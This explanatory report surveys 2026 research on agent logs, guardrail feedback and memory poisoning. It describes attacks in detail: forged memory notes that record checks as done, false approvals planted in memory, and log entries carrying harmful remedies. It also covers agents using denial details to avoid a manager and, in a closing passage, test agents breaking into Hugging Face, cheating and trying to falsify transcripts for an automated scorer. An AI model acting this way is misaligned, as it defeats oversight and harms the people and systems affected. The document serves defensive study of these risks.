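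Newer models are still vulnerable to other attacks. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) tested an attack on the agent's planning, using AgentDojo's tasks. Enforcement outside the model cut the attack's success rate from 47.3% to 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku. With Grok-4 included, the rate fell from 56.2% to 15.4%, so the protection varied by model. Checks outside the model are probably still worth having, but LogAct's figures don't show how much they would add to a current model.

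### Agents that read other agents' logs

Another experiment tested whether an agent could take over a stalled job by reading the log. An agent had to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each of 2,000 folders. The job normally took a minute or two. When the eighth run passed a three-minute limit, the researchers stopped the agent and started a second one. They gave it the intentions from the first agent's log and told it to redo the last intention, ideally without repeating work, and to fix anything obviously slow.

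The second agent first read the output file and found 1,184 finished folders. It got this count from the file rather than the log, presumably because a single intention covered the whole loop. From the log, it got the first agent's code, which listed and sorted every file in each folder's tree before processing the folder. This was very slow on a network drive. After about half a minute of investigation, the second agent rewrote that step and finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The new code was about 290 times faster per folder.

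The paper doesn't report whether the old and new code produce the same checksum for the same folder. The new code uses a function that lists only one level of a folder at a time, so some of the speedup may have come from skipping subfolders, unless the code also went through them separately. An auditor couldn't tell from the result "Processed 816 folders" alone, but could rerun the code, which is recorded in the intention.

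The experiment was a single run, chosen because it was slow, and it didn't compare the second agent with one that had only the task and the output file. It supports the claim that a log can help an agent diagnose a fault. The second agent worked under a policy that committed every action without a vote, so the experiment didn't test whether Voters would keep a recovering agent from doing damage.

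The last experiment used logs as shared context. Six agents, with a coordinator, added type annotations (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to a large Python codebase. In one set-up, they could only message each other. In the other, a supervisor agent also read all their logs from time to time and sent them useful information. With the supervisor, the team fixed 17% more files in the same time and used 41% fewer tokens, or roughly half as many tokens per file.

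Much of the saving came early, when every agent was struggling with the same problems building the code. The supervisor found a fix in one agent's log and passed it to the rest. Later it stopped agents from working on the same files. The researchers also tried asking the agents to share this kind of information among themselves, but the agents tended to forget as their contexts filled up with the task.

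The paper describes one comparison on one codebase, with no repeated runs, so the percentages could easily change. The mechanism is plausible, especially for agents that share the same tools and repeatedly run into the same problems, but it could also spread mistakes. A wrong fix that the supervisor picks up from one log can reach all six agents.

### ActiveGraph and the log as the agent

A month after LogAct, Yohei Nakajima, an investor who created the early autonomous agent BabyAGI, published a design based on a similar idea, ActiveGraph, in *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026). In ActiveGraph, the log is the only original record. Software uses it to rebuild the agent's current state as a graph of objects and the relations between them. Small programs called behaviours monitor the graph, react to changes, and write new events to the log.

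Each event records which component produced it and which earlier event caused it, if any. In one example, an agent researches three companies for an investor, and the log has 671 events, including 103 model calls. A reader can trace a claim in the final memo back to the document and the model call it came from. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe such a link for dreaming.

LogAct requires a decision before every action, while ActiveGraph focuses on reconstructing a run afterwards. In its strict replay mode, ActiveGraph reruns the behaviours using the recorded replies from models and tools, and stops at the first event that differs from the log. It can also branch a run at any event to try an alternative, without repeating the earlier model calls.

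A clean replay proves that the log can reproduce the run, which is weaker than LogAct's consistency. If a payment tool returned "paid" but the money never arrived, every replay will still contain "paid". Nakajima acknowledges that a replay repeats only the record of an outside action, not the action itself. Sehgal (2026), in a separate talk also titled *The Log Is The Agent*, likewise notes that a log preserves only the agent's view of the world.

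Nakajima's first paper reports no results on how well agents perform. In a later talk, *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)*, Nakajima (2026) showed a score of 85.6% on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories. The system searched the raw log for messages related to the question and included the messages just before and after each one, without using summaries. The talk doesn't give enough detail for a fair comparison with other memory systems.

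In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) went further and used logged failures to improve an agent. A program sorted the failures by cause, a model proposed a repair, and the system kept the repair only if it passed several tests, including one on a separate set of questions. Across five random splits of LongMemEval's questions, accuracy on the separate set rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four cases and by 1 point in the fifth. Only two of the gains were statistically significant on their own. The log also keeps rejected repairs so that later attempts can avoid repeating them. But the sorting program relies on the benchmark's labels showing where the right evidence is, which an agent in real use would not have.

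## Telling an agent why its action was blocked

The most direct way to use an enforcement record as context is to return it to the agent whose action triggered it, as LogAct does with its abort entries. Designers have to decide how much to explain. A fuller explanation may help the agent finish the task properly, but it may also show the agent exactly what the rule covers. Several papers from 2026 measured the benefit, but the risk has received less attention.

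### From a bare refusal to the full policy

For the refused refund, the options look roughly like this:

| Feedback | What the agent would receive |
| --- | --- |
| Bare refusal | The refund was not issued |
| Safety rating | Unsafe |
| Rule and suggestion | Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval; ask a manager to approve this one |
| Full policy | All the refund rules before it starts work and, after a denial, the code of the check that the refund failed |

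*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that tells an agent which rule blocked its action, marked "Blocked", and what to do next, marked "Suggestion". In one example, a coding agent added a search feature to a web service and tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked this because the agent hadn't run a security scan on the new code, and the message named the scanner to use. The agent ran it and found a flaw that would have let attackers send their own commands to the database. The agent fixed the flaw, passed the scans and published the code.

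FORGE can also limit what the model sees when it tries again. In another example, a manager's agent asked a personal agent whether an employee was free that week, and the draft answer mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. FORGE rejected the draft. For the second attempt, the model received only the draft and the reason for its rejection, not the private messages the draft was based on. The new answer gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues argue that a model in this position can only remove information. It could still leave in some private details, because the draft contains them and the check on the new answer relies on a model that can miss things.

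*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Google, goes further and shows the agent the policy itself, including the code for each check, before it starts. A model writes a new policy for each task, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. After a denial, the agent also learns which argument failed which check. For example, if the user asks for a refund to whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear there.

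A detailed denial can help engineers too. One of Sapien's policies expected the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". A bare refusal in the log would look like an agent violating a policy, but if the log includes the failed check, an engineer can see that the policy itself was wrong.

### LeanGuard's comparison

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an explanation is better than a bare refusal. LeanGuard checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. Five Qwen models of different sizes attempted 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that covers a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each model tried each task once with no guard, once with bare refusals and once with feedback. The feedback listed the failed rules, the supporting evidence and a hint,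 such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

| Result, all five models | No guard | Bare denial | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later recovered | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

An agent recovers when it meets the missing requirement and the action then goes through. The higher recovery rate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The evidence that feedback increased completed tasks is weaker (p = 0.13), since a rise of two points or more would appear about one time in eight even if feedback had no effect. Feedback therefore seems to help agents recover from a denial, but the experiment doesn't establish that it helps them complete more tasks.

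Many of the denied actions had no legitimate route to approval, so the 9% recovery rate is better than it sounds. Of the 1,613 denials of both types under LeanGuard's rules, 344 were for actions that the agent had already done or that the policy ruled out entirely, so the right response was to stop. Another 534 were for tools the agent had no permission to use, and nearly all of these involved phone company agents trying to operate the customer's own device.

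Feedback also made agents less likely to repeat a blocked call. Agents made the same call and were denied again after 30% of bare denials, compared with 22% of denials with feedback. The smallest model didn't improve on this measure and recovered five times with or without feedback. The second smallest made 144 blocked calls with feedback, compared with 271 without it.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, completed fewer tasks with feedback (71.2%) than with bare denials (75.9%). Sankar and colleagues found that in 35 of the 43 tasks it completed only with bare denials, the agent with feedback had never received a denial, so the feedback can't explain those failures. The drop is probably mostly chance, because the model attempted each task only once in each set-up and the simulated customer could behave differently each time. The other four models' gains of 2.2 to 5.8 points also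 come from single attempts, so they could also be due to chance.

The team also tested whether software could work out a permitted version of a denied call. For 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong value, the software found a permitted version and proved that the rules allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so nobody knows whether they would have helped. They would also need care, because in a case like the £900 television the nearest permitted refund is £500, which would satisfy the rule but leave the customer £400 short.

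Palumbo and colleagues found larger gains with stronger models when they tested FORGE on the same benchmark. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. But they compared FORGE with no enforcement, so their figures don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the block.

### When feedback affects safety

LeanGuard stops a forbidden call however the agent responds to the explanation. In *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the agent's response matters more. A guard model reviews each proposed call and puts its assessment in the agent's context before the tool runs, so that the agent can reconsider. The full assessment covers the history of the run, whether the user's request is harmful, and whether the call is linked to a planted instruction, followed by a safety rating. The researchers compared it with the rating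 alone:

| Feedback | Planted attacks that succeed | User tasks completed | Harmful requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full assessment | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

The rating alone produced most of the safety improvement, but the full assessment cut the remaining attacks by almost three quarters. The same guard produced both kinds of feedback, so the difference presumably comes from how the agent reacted. The agent was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, now an old model, and a current one might need less explanation.

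Mou and colleagues also compared feedback with stopping the task. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent and the same guard model, attacks succeeded about 1% of the time either way. The agent completed 42.8% of user tasks with feedback and 20.8% when the system stopped the task at the first sign of an attack. The system that stopped tasks also filtered the agent's inputs, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

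Neither comparison shows whether the content of the explanation matters. The full assessment is longer than a rating, and perhaps any extra text would make an agent more careful. Testing this requires a version with uninformative text.

### Predictions, blanks and nonsense

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In a predictive guardrail, a second model forecasts the consequences of a proposed action. Its feedback is a prediction, so it can be wrong in ways that a record of a broken rule usually isn't.

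The researchers first varied how much authority the forecast had, using four agent models. When agents could choose whether to ask for a forecast, safety scores on office-style tasks fell for two models and rose for the other two. When the guardrail could block actions and request a revision, all four models' safety scores rose, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three models completed less of their work. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens as having no guardrail. On simulated household tasks, three of the four models completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmed safety when the guardrail could block actions.

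The team then altered the feedback that the blocking guardrail sent. In the empty condition, the agent received no explanation. Other versions replaced the explanation with unrelated text, damaged its key words, or used filler of about the same length. In all four, the guardrail's risk judgement stayed the same. A fifth version reversed the judgement itself, so that the guardrail tended to block actions it had predicted to be safe and admit those it had predicted to be risky. Finally, a sandbox condition tried each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. The paper gives these scores out of 100 for Qwen3.5-27B:

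| Condition | Safety | Task completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal feedback | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was slightly safer with unrelated text than with a real explanation, but it completed much less. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern with empty, unrelated and damaged feedback. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, all three kinds of feedback lowered both safety and completion scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a guardrail can make an agent safer even if the agent doesn't use the predictions properly.

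This is compatible with LeanGuard's results. If the guardrail decides what to block, a useless explanation may do little harm to safety, but it gives the agent less help finding a permitted way to finish. Good explanations therefore matter mainly for completing the work, at least where something other than the agent enforces the rule. Gemini is a partial exception, since its safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 with sandbox results in place of forecasts, while it completed slightly more work.

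The reversed condition shows that a high safety score can be misleading. Qwen had its highest safety score when the guardrail's judgement was backwards, because it got very little done and so had few chances to break a rule. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety in this condition but 4.7 for completion.

Permission can also mislead an agent. In one benchmark, an agent prepared a compliance filing and asked for a forecast, which showed zero risk. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded an access violation. A log entry marked "allowed" shows that an action passed one check, but an agent with that entry in its context may treat it as proof that the action is right.

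### Denials from earlier runs

In all of these experiments, the agent received feedback on its own action during the same run. None of the five papers reports a test in which the system stored a denial and gave it to a later run or a different agent, so their results can't show that a shared log of denials would help.

Stored denials may produce a different result, because feedback within a run concerns the current task and the rule in force at that moment, while a stored denial may concern another customer, an agent with different permissions, or a limit that has since changed. Even within a run, LeanGuard, from Sankar and colleagues, limits a customer's confirmation to one exact action in one state of the database, and the agent can use it only once. A memory that "the customer confirmed and the exchange went through" would omit those conditions.

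Still, one of FORGE's tests shows where stored denials could save effort. A group of agents assessed whether certain drugs were linked to health problems, and each agent had to register in every session before it could read the US drug regulator's labels. Across 15 runs, FORGE blocked 40 attempts to read the labels without registering. Each time, the agent read the denial, registered and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct, but the average run took 67.3 seconds, compared with 59.4 without FORGE. A stored note to register first might have prevented most of those denials, and sharing it would carry little risk because the rule sets no limit that an agent could learn to stay under.

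Some enforcement records, however, are useful to an auditor because they contain the information the rule protects, which can also be a reason to keep agents from reading them. FORGE's privacy example records the exchanges between agents but keeps them out of every agent's memory, and the agents can't read the record. If they could, the rejected draft about the doctor's appointments would be available to the agents that weren't supposed to see it.

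A proper test of shared denials would run the same tasks with no stored denials, with stored denials alone, and with stored denials plus explanations. It would need to measure how much work the agents completed and how many rules they broke, as well as how many new denials they received.

### Showing where the rule stops

A denial that states the £500 limit can also help an agent avoid asking a manager. The studies above didn't measure how often agents use detailed denials this way, so the size of the risk is unknown.

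The shop could leave out the figure. "A manager must approve this refund" gives the agent its next step, while the log keeps the limit, the rule and its version for the auditor. The log should also record the shorter message, because an investigator may need to know whether the agent had been told the limit. But an agent that doesn't know the limit can't plan around it legitimately either, and will probably propose more refunds that the gateway will refuse.

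Hiding the figure is weak protection anyway, since the agent can roughly estimate the limit from the refunds that go through. A better test of a rule is whether it still works when the agent knows it. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien this way by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any series of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. As part of this, they gave another agent the policy and had it search for such a series. Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, which fixed rules can't easily judge. But on Toolathlon, 16% of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy was looser than it needed to be.

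The shop's rule is too loose in the same sense if it checks each refund separately. Sapien and LeanGuard both support rules that account for earlier actions, so the shop could apply the £500 limit to the total refunded on an order. An agent trying to avoid involving a manager would then gain little from knowing the limit. The shop should try to fix the rule before it resorts to withholding details.

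### What a falling number of denials means

Denials are likely to fall once agents receive explanations, but a lower count alone is weak evidence of better compliance. In LeanGuard's figures, blocked calls fell by 264, while recoveries rose by only 14. Roughly half of the fall came from agents attempting each denied action fewer times, and the rest came from fewer distinct actions being denied. Some agents may have found another permitted route, and others may have given up.

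The count also includes denials unrelated to misconduct. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in the two set-ups, 72 of them because of software faults and 164 only because they broke rules stricter than the benchmark's own. Fixing the software or relaxing those rules would reduce the count without any change in the agents.

In an even clearer example, Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools, which the agent could read in advance. Across 388 runs on AgentDojo, Sapien denied 54 calls. The list denied only one, because agents saw which tools were missing and stopped without trying them. But the list was the weaker control, ruling out 83% to 87% of attacks, about ten percentage points less than Sapien.

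A denial followed by an approval can look in a log as if the agent corrected its mistake, even when it didn't. In one of the household tasks that Zhao and colleagues describe, the guardrail stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off, which the simulation didn't allow. The agent proposed pouring again, the guardrail gave the action a lower risk score, and the agent poured the water beside the live strip.

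If the shop's refund denials fell from 40 in November to 10 in December, it would need other records to find out why:

| Possible reason | What the shop should find |
| --- | --- |
| The agent now asks managers first | More approvals, with large refunds still reaching customers |
| The agent avoids large refunds | Fewer refund requests above £500 and valid claims left unpaid |
| The rule has a gap | Orders with more than £500 refunded in total and no approval |
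| The shop changed the rule | A different rule version in the December entries |
| The log is missing entries | More refusals on the gateway's own counter than in the log |

Several of these can be true at once, and agents may also respond to checks by concealing what they do. The shop should at least report denials alongside the number of refunds proposed and paid. LeanGuard's agents, for example, proposed about 7% fewer calls when they received feedback, so the share of calls blocked fell proportionally less than the number blocked, from 8.0% to 6.3%.

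## False history planted in agent memory

The denials in the previous section were genuine records of what an agent had tried, but an agent can also act on a record of something that never happened. A refund agent that needs a manager's approval may check its memory for that approval. If someone has planted a false note there that a manager approved the £900 refund on order 4471, the agent may pay without asking anyone, because its memory shows that the rule has been followed.

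Context poisoning means planting false or malicious text where an agent will later read it as its own history or as trusted information. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the text is in the model's context, but a planted memory can reappear in any later run, long after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

### Where the falsehood enters

A false memory can come from three different faults, and each needs a different repair:

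| Fault | In the refund case | What the shop should fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A faithful log of a malicious input | The log contains a customer's message claiming that a manager approved the refund | Nothing in the log, but the agent shouldn't receive the claim as trusted context |
| A false entry in the log | A compromised plug-in adds an approval that nobody gave | The plug-in's access, with a correction added to the log |
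| A false lesson from a true log | The log shows that the customer claimed an approval, and the summary states that a manager approved | The memory, and the process that wrote it |

*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, makes similar distinctions, testing planted memory content, fabricated records and overly broad lessons separately. An agent can draw an overly broad lesson from records that are all true. If the shop's agent handles large refunds only during a product recall, when the shop has suspended its limit, it may conclude that large refunds never need a manager.

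### How outside text becomes experience

False history usually reaches an agent's context in a few steps. The agent reads outside text, and the harness records the session. Some process turns part of that record into memory. In a later run, the memory system retrieves the text because it resembles the current task, and the harness places it in the context next to the agent's genuine notes, often without its source.

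*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes into memory. Outside text can include an instruction to remember something, or the agent can save the text under a general instruction to keep whatever seems relevant. Compaction can carry it into a summary. The agent can also turn a completed task, including any step an attacker added, into a reusable procedure. In tests on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attacks got the intended text into memory. One type of attack imitates the agent's own records of past successes, so the agent stores an invented success and later repeats it.

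*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked planted text through five memory systems. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They also tested text that another model had tuned for each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | The same, with tuned text |
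| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. It keeps fairly complete records of each session, but its search returns short facts drawn from them. In one banking run, the stored record contained the planted text in full, while the facts that reached the agent left it out. An auditor could have found the attack in that record. A log shared by auditors and agents needs roughly this separation between what is stored and what the agent retrieves, though Graphiti's designers may not have intended it as a defence.

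Agents also acted on the planted text less often when their memory was fuller. When the researchers mixed the types of task and first loaded about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation into memory, agents acted on the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even so, 45% of the runs with Memora had at least one affected task, and a single one could be enough to cause harm if it is a payment.

Planted text can also multiply, because when an agent acts on it, the harness records that session and the memory system may store a new copy. In A-MEM, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved the original, untuned text also retrieved at least one later copy. By then the history is partly true, because the agent has done what the text describes. An investigator who looks only at recent sessions would find an established practice and might not realise that an outsider started it.

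### Forged reasoning

Early attacks mostly planted examples. AgentPoison (2024) placed malicious examples in an agent's memory or knowledge base, where a trigger in a later request would retrieve them. The attacker needed a way to write to the store, but the MINJA attack removed that requirement in 2025 by using ordinary queries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how MINJA tricks an agent into carrying out a malicious plan and then saving it.

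*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, FARMA, that forges the agent's record of its own reasoning. FARMA plants notes that record a required check as already done, then adds more notes that cite the earlier ones as precedent. None of the notes contains an instruction to the agent. The attacker can write to the agent's memory, perhaps through a compromised plug-in, but cannot change the agent's code or instructions.

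The team tested three simulated agents, with 50 trials for each combination of agent and model. An agent that imported health records skipped validation in every trial on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The team tested the other two agents only on GPT-4o-mini. A question-answering agent skipped verification in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent skipped comparing products in 48%. A trial counted as a success for the attacker only if the same agent had behaved safely with an empty memory.

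Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the last two agents did better because they had other evidence, such as product listings. The health records agent had to choose between importing directly and validating first, and it had nothing to contradict its memory. A refund agent deciding whether it still needs a manager is in a similar position. All three models are old, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

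The forged notes defeated A-MemGuard, a defence that checks for memories that conflict with the rest, because the forgeries had become the majority. They also carried labels marking them as the agent's own verified work, and such provenance labels are useful only if an attacker cannot write them.

The team's defence, SENTINEL, scores each note on its wording and structure. It cut the attack's success rate to 0% for health records and shopping and 6% for question answering, and it rejected none of 326 genuine notes. But the researchers took its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates, much as Meta's team wrote LogAct's rules from the attacks used to test them. In a preliminary test with reworded forgeries, SENTINEL gave no significant protection.

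### Proof-of-Execution Memory

A note's wording is weak evidence that a check was completed, because a forged note uses the same words as a genuine one. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) therefore ignore the note and look for evidence that the check took place. Their system, PoEM, keeps a separate ledger of the safety steps the agent has carried out. Only the trusted code that performs those steps can write to the ledger, and a hash chain with a secret key makes tampering detectable.

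PoEM doesn't inspect memories before storing them. A forged note can enter memory, and the agent can read it and be misled. The check comes when the agent decides to skip a safety step:

1. The agent proposes to skip step S, such as validation, for subject x, such as a particular source of health records.
2. PoEM verifies the ledger's hash chain. If the chain is broken, the ledger counts as proving nothing.
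3. PoEM searches the ledger for an event e that records the same step for the same subject.
4. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise, PoEM makes the agent perform it.

With L as the ledger, the agent may skip S for x only if L's chain is intact and L contains an event e with action(e) = S and subject(e) = x. Rewording the note doesn't help an attacker, because the test doesn't use the note. The only legitimate way to create a matching event is to run the check, which the attacker wanted to avoid.

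Rahman and Kim tested PoEM on three scenarios modelled on FARMA's, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared it with their own version of SENTINEL and simple versions of other defences. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Reworded forgeries that succeed | Justified skips still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 67% |
| Reject unusual notes | 85% | 100% |
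| Accept only signed notes | 99% | 100% |
| Always run the check | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

Signing failed because the attacker in this test works through a component that has permission to write memories. The signature correctly identifies that component but doesn't show whether the note is true. SENTINEL did badly on both measures, since it also rejected genuine notes worded like an audit log.

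PoEM's 0% follows almost directly from its design. If every skip needs a ledger entry and the attacker cannot write one, a forged note cannot cause a skip, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The attacks on PoEM itself are more informative. PoEM blocked Rahman and Kim's attempts to forge a ledger entry without the key, to pass off a real check of one source as a check of another, and to persuade the agent that a source was exempt. A simplified version that ignored the hash chain and the subject failed against the first two attacks, so both parts of the test are necessary.

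PoEM added little overhead. With 1,000 entries in the ledger, a check took 1.46 milliseconds, about 0.12% of the time for one call to GPT-4o-mini, and each entry took up about 200 bytes. Checks take longer as the ledger grows because PoEM verifies the whole chain each time. At 100,000 entries, a check took 150 milliseconds. Rahman and Kim kept the ledger in the computer's working memory, so a ledger that had to survive a crash would add more overhead.

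The comparison is rather harsh on the simplest defence, always running the check. This defence scores zero for justified skips because the experiment counts every repeated check as lost work. If a check takes a second, repeating it is simpler than maintaining a ledger and catches data that has changed since the last check. PoEM makes more sense when the check is slow or needs a person, as a refund approval does.

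PoEM protects only the decisions that developers connect to it, so a forged note can still lead to other harmful actions. Its entries don't expire, so a source that passed validation in March would still count as validated in December, even if its data had changed. An attacker who obtains the key, or who can trigger the genuine step, also defeats the system.

Rahman and Kim don't discuss the result of the check, and their ledger entries have no field for it. The entries record the step, the subject, the position in the run and the hashes. A validation that ran and failed could therefore leave an entry that justifies skipping the next one. This would be a serious gap for approvals, because an entry could show that the agent asked a manager without showing whether the manager agreed.

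### Testing a claimed approval

The shop could protect its refund agent in a similar way. Before the agent acts on a remembered approval, the shop's software would search the raw log of the approval system, which the agent cannot write to. Suppose the agent's memory contains "manager approved the £900 refund on order 4471":

| What the search finds | What the software should do |
| --- | --- |
| No approval for order 4471 | Send the request to a manager |
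| An approval for a different order | Send the request to a manager |
| An approval for £600 on order 4471 | Send the request to a manager |
| A request for £900 that the manager refused | Deny the refund |
| An approval for £900 that the agent has already used | Deny the second payment |
| An unused approval for £900 | Allow the refund |

The subject of the search has to include the amount as well as the order, or the £600 approval would cover a £900 payment. The software also has to count how often the agent has used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that when agents retry a task or resume after a crash, a single approval can lead to several executions. They recommend keeping the count outside the prompt so that a crash or a summary cannot erase it. PoEM keeps no such count because one validation can reasonably justify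 many imports.

The software has to search the log of the system where managers give approvals. The agent's own log may contain only the customer's claim, so a search there could seem to confirm the false memory.

### A true log and a false lesson

An agent's own summaries can introduce false history by recording claims as facts, even when no attacker has access to the log or the memory. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse. A summary keeps a claim but omits its source, so a later agent gives the claim more authority than it deserves.

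Researchers built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim. In one, the user stated it directly, while in the other it came only from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. Seven current or recent models then wrote memories from these histories, using seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from popular memory systems. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, at least one claim gained authority that its source didn't have. In the remaining combination, the memories left out every claim that came only from such a source.

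The problem was less constant than the 48 out of 49 figure suggests. On average, the models gave 17.8% of the unauthorised claims too much authority, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and left out the other 74%. But they gave too much authority to about two-thirds of the claims that reached memory.

When memories had no sources, agents had almost no way to tell good ones from bad ones. They took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases and the requested action in 49.4% of the authorised ones. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate label stating what the memory could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the text also named the source. In a full run where a model assigned the labels, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

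The shop would have to adapt the labels. The benchmark treats direct statements from the user as authorised and everything from a tool as unendorsed. For refund approvals, the shop needs nearly the opposite, because a customer cannot approve their own refund, while a result from the approval system should count as authorised. Zhan and colleagues allow for this, since they treat the labels as policy that depends on the intended use.

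### Keeping an attacker's text without trusting it

A log that accurately records malicious input is harder to deal with, because it contains no error to correct. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes this point about cloud services, whose users choose some of the text in the logs. A provider should record that text accurately, but doing so passes an attacker's words to every model that reads the log.

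In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that read logs to diagnose and repair computer systems. As outsiders with no special access, they caused errors whose log entries contained a false explanation and a harmful remedy. Across 180 trials on three simulated services, the agents adopted the attacker's remedy 90% of the time (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Rahman and Kim found the reverse pattern with forged reasoning, which fooled stronger models more easily, so neither result shows that more capable models are generally easier or harder to fool.

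The agents sometimes added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the software in use, which made the diagnosis more convincing to reviewers. If the operator then stored the agent's report as a lesson, an accurate log of an attack would have led to a false memory that included real evidence.

Agents can misread logs even when nobody has planted anything. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), eight models investigated cloud logs and could run commands to fix problems they found. The share of trials in which they ran planted commands word for word ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The test also included harmless logs, including reports of incidents that engineers had already resolved. Llama ran a dangerous command in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did in 18%. When the models were told only to report their findings, none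 ran a dangerous command on the harmless logs. Newer models may do better, but the result suggests that an agent can mistake a record of what someone once did for an instruction to do it again.

Before the agent reads a log entry, Pasquini and colleagues' defence replaces the parts that an outsider could have written with placeholders such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused ten errors. Human operators still have the unchanged raw log. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence, none succeeded.

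This works well for computer faults because the agent rarely needs a user's exact words to find the cause. It also depends on finding every field an outsider can write to. A refund agent has to read what the customer wrote, so the shop would have to pass the message on as an unverified claim and rely on the approval search to prevent payment. The shop could also keep the message out of the agent's long-term memory. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a similar rule for reports from outside tools. If the tool cannot prove a report is genuine, people can still view it, but the system cannot learn from it.

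The auditor needs the original message even though its claim was false. The message explains why the agent treated the payment as approved, and its exact wording can help an investigator find other sessions that received the same text. Removing it would make the payment look like an unexplained error and might destroy the only evidence of the attack.

A log of tool calls alone is often not enough to trace such a case. Shah and Kathrotia built 240 test runs, half of them with deliberate faults such as false instructions in a tool's output or summaries that lost their sources. A log of tool calls detected 16.7% of the faulty runs, while a log that also recorded what entered and left the agent's context and memory detected 98.3%. They designed the faults and the fuller log together, so the 98.3% is probably too high. The 16.7% is more believable, because a payment based on a false memory looks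 like any other payment unless the log also shows which memory the agent read and where it came from.

That link is useful only while the original session still exists. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend keeping the parts of a session that a memory was based on for as long as the memory itself. Anthropic's Managed Agents doesn't enforce this, since a customer can delete the session without deleting the memory.

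## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, where agents expected their transcripts to be judged

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them.

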